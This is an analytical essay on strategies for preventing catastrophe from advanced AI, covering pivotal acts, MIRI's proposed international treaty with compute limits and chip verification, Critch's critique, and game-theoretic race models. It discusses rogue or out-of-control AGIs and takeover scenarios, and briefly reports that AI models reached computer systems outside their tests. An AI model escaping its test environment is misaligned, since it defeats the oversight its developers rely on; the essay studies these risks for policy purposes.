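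Even on Carlsmith's view, a group with a few months' lead can't count on the right disaster happening in those months.

### Getting it to work

A plan may achieve almost nothing if it is only nearly complete. A team might get 90% of the way through designing a protein factory that it needs to build molecular machines. According to a summary of his reply in the same exchange, Soares thought this would let the team do a lot of cool things but wouldn't "90%-save the world". Carlsmith had objected that technologies usually improve by degrees. The first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years of improvements before one could cross the Atlantic. He is right about how people learn to build things, but other governments would certainly respond to a failed attempt to shut down their AI projects, a problem that early aeroplane builders didn't face.

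The act's chance of success also depends on how much intelligence matters in a conflict. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to compensate. Tyre argues that a pre-emptive pivotal act becomes more necessary the more such conflicts favour intelligence over resources.

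A pivotal act by a small group is most likely to work under the conditions that make it most necessary. If a small advantage in intelligence can beat a huge advantage in drones, a careful laboratory could overcome much richer opponents, but a rogue AI could later do the same. If resources usually win, the laboratory would probably fail, but governments would have a better chance of containing a rogue AI.

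In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes argues that well-behaved AGIs guarding people against out-of-control ones would be at a disadvantage even if they were just as clever. Their owners would want them to obey the law, respect property and wait for permission, while an out-of-control AGI could do whatever worked. It is also often easier to destroy things than to protect them. A pivotal act that only sets good AGIs to guard against others may therefore achieve less than its planners expect, unless the guards can do things that nobody would normally allow.

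### Making it last

In the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2017, the first task AGI is far weaker than a superintelligence and couldn't defend anyone against one. Its operators would have to keep watching every other project and stop any that might create a superintelligence. They could also veto every other use of superhuman AI, including uploading people or making them smarter. If they used that veto badly, they could ruin the future even if humanity survived. The effect of the act would therefore depend on how a small group of people behaved for years afterwards.

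Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* is about what might happen inside such a group. It assumes, very generously, that a team of people who have enhanced their own intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from every other project, and keeps them all calm and sane. They can then take as long as they like to decide what kind of Sovereign to build. A majority can vote to launch one or to take away a member's vote.

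The team has improved its enhancement method over several generations, using each new version on only a quarter of the members in case of side effects. After the upload, the newest generation of enhanced members realise that the latest version has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and disenfranchise them, so they have a strong reason to get a Sovereign launched first. They are also the cleverest members of the team and probably very persuasive. They could truthfully warn the others that the next generation might develop alien values and hide them.

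The rush is dangerous because the goal they give the Sovereign may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Cederborg gives the example of a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. This version used a kind of parliament to settle disagreements, and it gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others. The flaw went undetected for years even though the proposal was well known. People who are good at making an AI pursue a goal may not be good at judging the goal, just as the engineers who put a man on the Moon weren't necessarily good at predicting how it would affect society.

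Ordinary politics could create the same pressure. In a second example, launching a Sovereign takes a two-thirds vote in a referendum, and a majority with enough votes is slowly shrinking. If it has 70% support and loses one percentage point a year, it can win only for the next three years. It may decide to launch while it can, even though no rival is forcing it to hurry.

Cederborg chose these details to show that such a rush is possible, so they are weak evidence of how likely it is. The holders might also avoid it by promising every faction a fixed share of influence that later votes can't remove. But they would have to think of that before they acted, and plans for pivotal acts tend to focus on rivals outside the group.

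### Why long chains come out too low

A chain of guesses like the one in the table can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. The entry *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that he listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures would then have implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

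The entry describes three mistakes behind such estimates. People don't adjust their views enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone well. They overlook other ways of reaching the end. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate. Soares writes that *n* steps with "reasonably uncertain" guesses tend to come out at about 1 in 2^*n*, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six.

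In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4%, a forecast that can't be scored before 2043. They admitted that any such calculation is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were general enough to cover most routes and that they had tried to imagine the earlier steps coming true when estimating the later ones. For instance, they expected people to build chip factories much faster in a world that already had the necessary algorithms.

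Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the correct result if those probabilities are correct. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. This requires several unlikely events, so anyone estimating its probability should multiply. In his 2022 report, he adds that reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide how much has to go right.

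The chain from a capability to a lasting result is more like Carlsmith's example than Silver's in that every step is needed, since an unused AI or a failed act can't save anyone. But the steps are surely connected. A group that managed to align a very powerful AI is probably unusually careful and competent, so its chances at the later steps should be better than average. If the last three numbers rise to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, the result rises from 1.8% to 5.9%. If the original five numbers were guesses about each step made without assuming that the others had gone well, the true answer could be as high as 30%, the chance of the least likely step.

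So 1.8% means very little, but the comparison between the rows is more reliable. The chance of success is the chance of having the capability multiplied by the chance of success for a group that has it, however closely the steps are connected. With the higher numbers, guaranteeing the capability still only doubles the result, to 11.8%. It also matters how the group got the capability. A laboratory that spent years building and aligning its own AI has shown some competence that a thief with a copy of the same AI has not.

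Other routes can raise the overall chance of success. If five groups each had an independent 1.8% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 8.7%, but there would also be five chances to cause a disaster. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which people list so many routes that success looks likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works, and people can easily give a far-fetched idea 10% out of politeness.

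Soares suggests breaking the opposite outcome into steps as well. A catastrophe might require that lethal AI becomes possible soon, that somebody builds it, that nobody stops them, and that every defence fails. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 24%. If only a pivotal act can prevent a catastrophe, this figure and the 1.8% can't both be right, because the two chances must add up to 100%.

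## Stopping dangerous AI by agreement, without a new AI capability

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that a pivotal act must require superintelligence, because otherwise "we could go do that thing right now". But people may have the means to do something and still not agree to do it. Governments could probably use inspectors, customs officers and police to stop companies from training more powerful AI, without new technology such as molecular machines. Yudkowsky couldn't bring about such a halt in 2021 because governments had no intention of imposing one.

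### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI worked on technical research for most of its history. By the end of 2020, its leaders had lost most of their hope in the programme they had started three years earlier and were looking for other plans. They still thought some use of aligned AI was more promising than a treaty, because a treaty that could stop the spread of AGI looked very hard to negotiate and enforce.

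In 2023, MIRI's researchers changed their minds and decided that an international agreement to stop dangerous AI was less unlikely than solving alignment in time. They had become more pessimistic about alignment, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. The public and politicians were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine that governments needed to agree on an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Later that year, the leader of the US Senate opened a meeting on AI by asking everyone present for their probability of doomsday.

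MIRI made an international halt its main goal, although it still thought the effort would very probably fail. As a fallback, it proposed that governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

MIRI came to see a treaty as more promising than aligned AI because it had grown a little more hopeful about the first and less hopeful about the second. It didn't announce that it had found the human act Yudkowsky had been missing.

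Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would create a new agency under a council of 15 countries. That November, MIRI's governance team published a revised proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would put the United States and China in charge, at least at first, because no halt can work without them and two countries can change the rules faster than 15.

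According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the smaller council decides by unanimous consent and has to approve short-notice inspections, so China could apparently veto an inspection in China. In the book's version, a majority of the council is enough. The newer draft relies partly on each country's intelligence services to catch what the inspectors miss.

### How a halt would work

The November draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does. Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone who uses more than 10^22 needs approval and has to let inspectors watch. Additional training of an existing model has its own limit of 10^23. These limits are low enough that nobody could legally retrain the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24, though people could go on using it.

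Governments can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are, so they would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any individuals. To find hidden chips, governments would trace sales, monitor electricity use and protect whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track, because NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

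The figure of 16 makes sense because sixteen H100s, each doing about 990 trillion operations a second, would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week if they ran perfectly, but would need two years to reach 10^24. A cheat who secretly linked ten groups of this size could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days, so inspectors would have to worry about many small groups of chips working together as well as about large data centres.

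Inspectors also have to find out what the chips in a known building are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a fairly simple method, in which inspectors physically restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. With the connections restricted, the owners can still run existing models but can't efficiently train a big new one.

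Many of the better methods don't exist yet:

| Task | What governments could do with existing technology | What would make it easier or more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of known chips | Count them, install cameras and visit regularly | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
| Check that nobody is training a large model | Restrict connections between groups of chips, after minor modifications | A secure processor beside each chip that records what it does |
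| Check a company's account of its work | Interview staff and examine records | A data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors can rerun part of the work |
| Stop someone who breaks the rules | Impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force | No new technology |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They thought most of the methods they examined would take years to develop. Until then, inspectors could often make up for missing technology with more access, so a country that wanted to keep its data centres private would have a strong reason to pay for the technology.

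### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't stop anyone else, the next group would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The earlier example of five groups shows how much one hold-out matters. Each group starts with a 10% yearly chance of destroying the world. If a halt cuts this to 1% for all of them after a year, the chance of surviving the first ten years is 38%. If one group stays outside the halt and its yearly risk remains 10%, the chance of survival falls to 16%.

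For this reason, the draft lets members act against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. They would start with trade restrictions and visa bans. If those failed, or in an emergency, they could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others, and stop when the dangerous work stopped.

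Bombing would probably work against a small country with one suspicious data centre, but it is much harder to imagine China bombing a data centre in Texas. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that if countries cannot switch off each other's chips, little besides reputational damage would keep the great powers from cheating. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would therefore have to want the halt for their own sake.

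### Why waiting makes it harder

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take less than 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years, so somebody could secretly train it in a week on 16 H100s.

The draft therefore also restricts research, which its authors say they dislike but consider unavoidable. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow and exempt work on topics such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

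*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines this problem in more detail. Inspectors can look for the chips that researchers need to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier. But AI will probably automate much of the work, and an AI won't report violations unless somebody has trained it to. A laboratory that once needed a hundred researchers, any of whom might report a violation, could then employ only ten people it trusts to keep quiet.

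A ban on training doesn't stop people from using the models they already have. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone builds an AI that can do much of AI research by itself, because after that governments would also have to control how people use models. In November 2025 they judged that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it that day. The leading companies now use AI for more of their research, so the same agreement would probably be less secure.

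More chips also make cheating faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause while the world's computing power keeps growing. In an invented example, a secret project started at the beginning of the pause would need a year to catch up with the frozen frontier. If the computing power available to it doubled annually, a project started two years later might need only three months. If the other country took three months to notice and respond, the agreement would by then no longer deter cheating. In Gan's own example, cooperation holds through month 18.9.

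Tracking new chips should slow a secret project's progress, since the project can grow only if it obtains untracked chips. Governments could nearly stop that progress by dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

Gan also concludes from the model that a country that pauses while in the lead would stay ahead for longer than its original lead suggests. Rivals catch up partly by learning from the leader, and they have less to learn as they get closer. The six-month estimate may therefore be too pessimistic, but the extra time is unlikely to replace an agreement.

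### How it would end

Like any other delay, a halt helps only if people use the time to solve alignment, or to make themselves smart enough to solve it, and if governments recognise when it is safe to continue.

Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set out the conditions under which everyone could declare success and stop. Their exit terms dealt mainly with a country that wants to leave early. By contrast, most supporters of an AI agreement want it to end eventually.

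Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. This would be hard to write into a treaty, because companies with a lot of money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of any test without meeting its purpose. A fixed end date is much clearer, but developers could spend the last year preparing to race as soon as the limits ended. As a compromise, Finke recommends that governments agree on a fixed period and create an organisation that uses the time to work out the conditions for what comes next.

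Countries might also need to leave the agreement in an emergency. Finke suggests four months' notice, because a company can build a frontier data centre in about that time and members shouldn't have to wait while an outsider overtakes them. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the other members may make sure that the departing country can't build superintelligence. A shorter notice period makes the agreement easier to sign but also makes it easier to cheat by leaving. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, a country that can leave after four months has made only a weak commitment.

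### Why some weapons treaties worked

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether governments could control AI as they had controlled nuclear weapons. Ngo thought that people find better ways to control a technology as they learn how it works. Nobody could have designed a good system of inspections before people knew how to enrich uranium, and limits on computing power looked much less useful before it became clear how much computing power modern AI needs.

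Yudkowsky replied that people had also learned a lot about biological weapons, and the treaties against those had failed. Carl Shulman, who joined them for this part, said governments had signed those treaties as a formality. They didn't care much about biological weapons, so they included no means of checking compliance. They also allowed "defensive" research that Shulman considered basically as bad as the offensive kind. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and he said it worked.

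Inspectors can help governments that already want to stop something, but can't give them that motivation. If governments agreed to past inspections only where they already cared, the inspections may deserve less credit than they seem to, and they are weaker evidence that an AI treaty with inspectors would work. Finke thinks countries accepted such intrusive checks because they feared nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

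Shulman thought that in the AI version of the bioweapons treaty, everyone would sign an unenforced statement of safety principles and then build AGI dangerously anyway. Yudkowsky found this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

An AI treaty would have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing that treaty, and North Korea signed it, left, and built them too. The world has survived these four failures, but the book's draft treaty is based on the view that it could not survive even one superintelligence.

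Yudkowsky accepted that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, compared with the wars before 1946. But he thought they were easier to control than AI because uranium isn't available everywhere, the centrifuges to enrich it were hard to build, and nobody could profit from starting a nuclear war. He argued that AI makes its owners more money as they make it more powerful, until it reaches a point that nobody can identify in advance and destroys everyone. Ngo pointed out that nuclear power also makes money. But a power company doesn't get richer by bringing its reactor closer to an explosion.

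Ngo and Yudkowsky also considered how quickly better software would undermine controls on chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power needed for a given task had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. Yudkowsky thought the great powers could have kept AGI under control for that long if it were as easy to recognise as a nuclear weapon and no more tempting to make more powerful. At the faster rate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 2,200 over seven years, so the controls would have to be much stricter. Yudkowsky also worried that somebody might discover a different way to build AI, after which governments would have to control individual chips.

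### Many institutions instead of one

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch uses "pivotal outcome" to mean the change humanity needs. He uses "pivotal process" to mean the work of many institutions bringing about that change together, instead of one institution doing so by a pivotal act.

He gives the example of an "AI immune system". The whole internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices around the world can send out electromagnetic pulses that disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one laboratory built all of this without asking anybody, it would be a pivotal act. It would be a process if some companies designed the devices and various governments chose to install them. Critch thinks the process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would be frightened by one laboratory's plan to change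 everything. (He also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm.)

Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking how the global dictatorship running the pulse devices would monitor every computer in the world and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen to talk about burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. Nobody can tell whether a vague proposal is gentler or only sounds gentler until its author fills in the details.

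This is a fair objection to the immune system, whose details are hard to fill in. Other commenters discussed at length how it would recognise a rogue AI. A crude detector will either shut down innocent people's computers or miss the AI. Engineers will probably have to keep updating a precise one, and the AI could attack the updates. So Critch's example would also need a technical ability nobody has, and spreading the work among many institutions wouldn't supply it.

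Bensinger was willing to consider processes but didn't want to rule out acts. He worried that a plan with many steps and participants is harder to check for mistakes, and that committees would slow down a careful project that had little time. He also distinguished between an action that is unlikely to cause harm and one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. When American regulators blocked coronavirus tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that bad tests might have done, but many more people suffered because there were no tests. Similarly, refusing to attempt any pivotal act might keep each laboratory from causing harm itself without making anyone safer.

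One of Critch's supporters gave pivotal acts, as people on LessWrong usually imagine them, a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger replied that, if anything saves the future, the chance that it will be a pivotal process is about the same. He suggested that each side encourage people to take the other's idea seriously.

MIRI's draft agreement offers one answer to this dispute by setting out a detailed process that involves many participants and could grow in stages. The United States and China might begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about their most powerful systems, and later test ways to verify limits on training. The draft also specifies the coercion, which Yudkowsky complained Critch had left vague. Abecassis, who helped write the draft, describes the members as a "defensive military coalition" and compares them to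 former enemies who united against an urgent threat.

People may reasonably find such an agreement frightening, but they can read its rules, object to them and vote for somebody else. They couldn't do that if a laboratory released a swarm of machines overnight. An agreement also uses power that governments already have, so nobody has to get a dangerous AI to carry out the plan.

### The White House accord

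American policy in 2026 did little to help supporters of a halt. In February, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in a speech in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June, Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews was voluntary. It was also confidential, so a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it.

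On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general). The accord followed reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached computer systems outside their tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and put independent board committees in charge of all of this.

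These are useful precautions, and an outside auditor might catch something a company would rather overlook. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company could choose its own auditor and standard.

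The accord contains none of the steps involved in a halt. It doesn't limit the size of the models the companies can train, require anyone to count their chips, or include China. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is fairly close to the nice, unenforced statement of principles that Shulman described, although he imagined governments signing it.

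A pivotal process might still begin with an accord like this. If the process happens piece by piece, its early steps will look unimpressive. The signatories allowed for turning their promises into law later, and the accord could also train auditors whom a stricter system would need. A better sign of progress would be a step that limits what the least careful developer can do, or makes such a limit much easier to impose. A public count of AI chips would be such a step, even if nobody restricted the chips yet.

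MIRI expects that an alarming near miss could make governments act quickly. The incidents before the accord were small tests of this idea, and they led to voluntary audits within months. A worse incident might lead to stronger measures, or only to more promises, since companies and governments would still have the same reasons to keep going.

If governments agreed to a halt and maintained it until people had solved alignment, they would drastically improve the odds without a new AI capability. They would rely on courts, inspectors and perhaps armies, along with better ways to monitor chips. A powerful AI is therefore not strictly necessary for a decisive change. Nor is it sufficient if its owners can't align it or don't dare to use it. Someone who expects governments never to agree can still conclude that only an AI would work, but that conclusion depends on a prediction about politics. MIRI,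 which has studied the AI approach for longer than almost anyone, now considers a political agreement less hopeless.

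## How rivals respond to a plan and to a capability

A laboratory that could shut down every other AI project may have no intention of doing so. Its owners know this, but rival companies and foreign governments can only guess. They can count its chips, test its public models and perhaps steal some of its files, but they cannot tell from this what the laboratory would do with a stronger system.

### What rivals can see

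*Demonstrating Restraint* cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game Go. They consistently treated it as a sign of American state power, although a company had built it and it could only play Go.

AI is also harder to measure than an air force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and each may enter a crisis expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a government that doesn't know its systems have been compromised will overrate its own strength.

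The holder of a powerful AI could try to reassure others by promising not to threaten them. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons why other countries might not believe such a promise from the United States. A government's behavior while others can still punish it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't. Its leaders may also change, or come to want more as more becomes possible. An aggressive government would make the same promise and wait. The promise would be convincing only if breaking it hurt such a government more than domination would benefit it, and a damaged reputation probably wouldn't hurt it that much.

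Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent a war, because rivals are unsure about several things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that it would then use its power to crush China. China would then see a 12.5% chance of disaster overall. A promise that lowered only the last figure, to 25%, would halve the overall chance, which might make a preventive attack look like a bad idea.

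A group that plans a pivotal act in the usual sense, which means disabling everyone else's AI projects, can't honestly offer even this much. It could promise to leave other countries' governments alone, but its plan requires it to attack the AI laboratories in those countries.

### Critch on planning to shut everyone else down

Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a plan for one team to build AGI and then forcibly shut down all the others does harm long before anyone could carry it out. By force he means hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, automated media campaigns to get competitors closed, and threats to do any of these. His argument covers only forcible shutdowns, not plans to upload researchers or make people smarter.

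In steps, it goes like this:

1. A group with such a plan has to hire people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world.
2. They will distrust other institutions, which will become unwilling to work with them.
3. As the group grows, its members will also start to distrust one another, especially newcomers whose opinions sound like an outsider's.
4. If the group gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may do something rash.
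5. Competitors will hear about the plan, partly from people who change jobs, and will fear for their property and perhaps their safety.
6. Frightened competitors who expect the winner to take everything will accept more risk to get there first.

The first three steps are predictions, and Critch gives no examples to support them. Armies and police forces also hire people who are willing to use force, and many of these organizations get on well with outsiders. But they answer to a government and follow published rules. A private company that planned to break into its competitors' buildings would have neither advantage. The fourth step seems right but has little to do with hiring, since any group with a short lead would feel the same pressure.

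The last two steps are the most convincing because they don't assume anything about the planners' characters, though they do assume that competitors think the plan might work. A laboratory that wants to melt every GPU won't frighten people much unless they expect it to be able to. People can also fear a capability when no plan is attached to it, so a laboratory that gives up its plan may not reassure anyone who assumes the worst about whoever builds AGI first.

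Critch accepts that somebody will probably build a lethal AGI if the world lets other projects continue, but denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI, so the company wouldn't have to do everything itself.

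One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organisations aren't worried about extinction. Telling these people that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", the commenter wrote, adding that these people were more pessimistic about persuading institutions, not committing a fallacy. This seems fair, but it makes their conclusion depend on a prediction about politics. The commenter still agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm. Urging it on laboratories one has no influence over might do that harm with little chance of leading to anything.

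Another commenter proposed that technical and political ability trade off, so a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Someone with an aligned AI the size of Jupiter wouldn't need anyone's permission, and someone who ruled the world wouldn't need the AI, but realistic plans need some of each. Critch liked this idea. It also means that the same AI might give a pivotal capability to a government with many allies but not to a company with none.

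A third commenter questioned a premise that Critch shares with his opponents, arguing that the leading group's AI might keep people safe even if other projects continued. It could produce vaccines, help rivals reach agreements, and threaten to shut down any AI that attacked. Such a threat would break fewer norms than shutting projects down in advance. The commenter later withdrew this. Someone defending the same view in the thread admitted that precautions take time, so a careful project might not keep its lead.

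A group could also try to avoid the harm by making no plan and deciding what to do only if it gained the power to act. That would make hiring easier. But outsiders can't tell a group with no plan from one keeping its plan secret, and a group that had never thought about the decision might make it badly.

### A race in which the risk is run once

In a note titled *Claim*, the EA Forum user yefreitor argues that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive an AI race. yefreitor models two equally capable groups that each decide whether to race towards powerful AI or stay out. Racing brings a risk of catastrophe, which gives each group a payoff of −1. If there is no catastrophe, a group gains more from winning than from the other group winning. If neither races, both get a payoff of 0.

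The note uses algebra, but an example with numbers is easier to follow. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40%, winning is worth 1, the rival's victory is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1. A group that races alone can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A group that stays out while its rival races gains nothing but still dies if there is a catastrophe, so it can expect −0.4. If both race, each wins half the time and can expect 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1. The last column of the table keeps these values but gives each racer its own 40% risk.

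| This group | Its rival | Expected result if the risk is run once | Expected result if each racer runs its own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Stays out | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Races | Races | −0.1 | −0.46 |
| Stays out | Races | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Stays out | Stays out | 0 | 0 |

If the risk is run once, each group does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.2 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't race, and −0.1 instead of −0.4 if the rival does. Both groups therefore race and get −0.1, though both would prefer that neither raced.

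This result depends on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. The note justifies this by supposing that whoever builds the first friendly AI can immediately control all other AI development. The winner would then carry out a pivotal act by stopping the loser from finishing an AI that might have killed everyone.

Without the act, both groups may finish, so the world faces two separate 40% risks. The chance of catastrophe rises to 64%, and each racer's expected result falls to 0.36 × 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.46. If one group is already racing, the other now does slightly better by staying out. One group will probably still race, since racing alone has an expected result of 0.2, and each would prefer to be that group.

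In this model, a credible pivotal act prevents the second project from also risking a catastrophe, but it removes a reason not to race. Which effect matters more depends on how dangerous AI is. At a 30% risk, both groups race with or without the act, and the act reduces the chance of catastrophe from 51% to 30%. At a 60% risk, nobody races without the act, because even a group racing alone would lose on average. If the winner could carry out the act, both groups might stay out, but they might also both race because each expected the other to. So the plan is most likely to backfire if AI is very dangerous, as most people who want a pivotal act believe it is.

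At a 60% risk, a group does better by racing only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to race. At 90%, it would have to be more than 94% sure. Two groups that agree AI is extremely dangerous can therefore both hold back despite a lot of doubt about each other's intentions. Mutual restraint is also a "trembling-hand" equilibrium, meaning one that survives a small chance that the other player makes a mistake, whenever racing alone would lose on average. The note's claim that it never is one is too pessimistic. The note warns that software did its algebra and that nobody had checked it carefully.

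Public statements can push these guesses in the wrong direction. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they quote Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who was unsure whether the Americans would race might reasonably conclude from such a statement that they will.

The note also treats the risk as fixed, although people in a hurry make more mistakes. If a race between two groups raised the single 40% risk to 55%, each racer's expected payoff would be −0.325, still better than the −0.4 from staying out. Letting the rival race alone would be better only if haste pushed the risk above 60%.

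Other models give more reason for hope. *Against racing to AGI* starts with a similar game, in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. It then lowers the score for a mutual race to 1, because haste makes AI more dangerous, and the score for racing alone to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it would still do better to race if its rival were certain to race. The paper argues that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing makes its rivals more likely to follow. Only the order of the scores matters, and the result depends on racing alone being no better than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth even 3.1, both countries would again have a reason to race.

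The countries may not be equally far along, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes this gap in its model of a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. The companies are more likely to slow down when safety research progresses faster, the danger is greater, or they are more patient. But racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can develop AI. As in yefreitor's note, a company that is behind does not directly add to the risk by developing faster, so it has less reason to slow down than if every project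 were a separate threat.

### Why waiting doesn't protect anyone

During the Cold War, a country that didn't attack could usually expect to survive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a race to AGI. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from it exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be launched, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of acting. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 50% chance of success needs a gain of more than 102. If the chance is only 10%, it needs more than 910. Submarines that nobody can find make π very small, so hardly any gain is large enough.

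According to the paper, a race to AGI has no equivalent of the submarine. If the leader's AI is aligned, the leader dominates everyone else without fear of retaliation. If it isn't aligned, the follower dies too. Waiting therefore doesn't keep the follower safe, just as staying out doesn't help the group in yefreitor's note. Without an agreement, a government that believes this can protect itself only by racing or by stopping the leader.

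### Sabotage before anyone dominates

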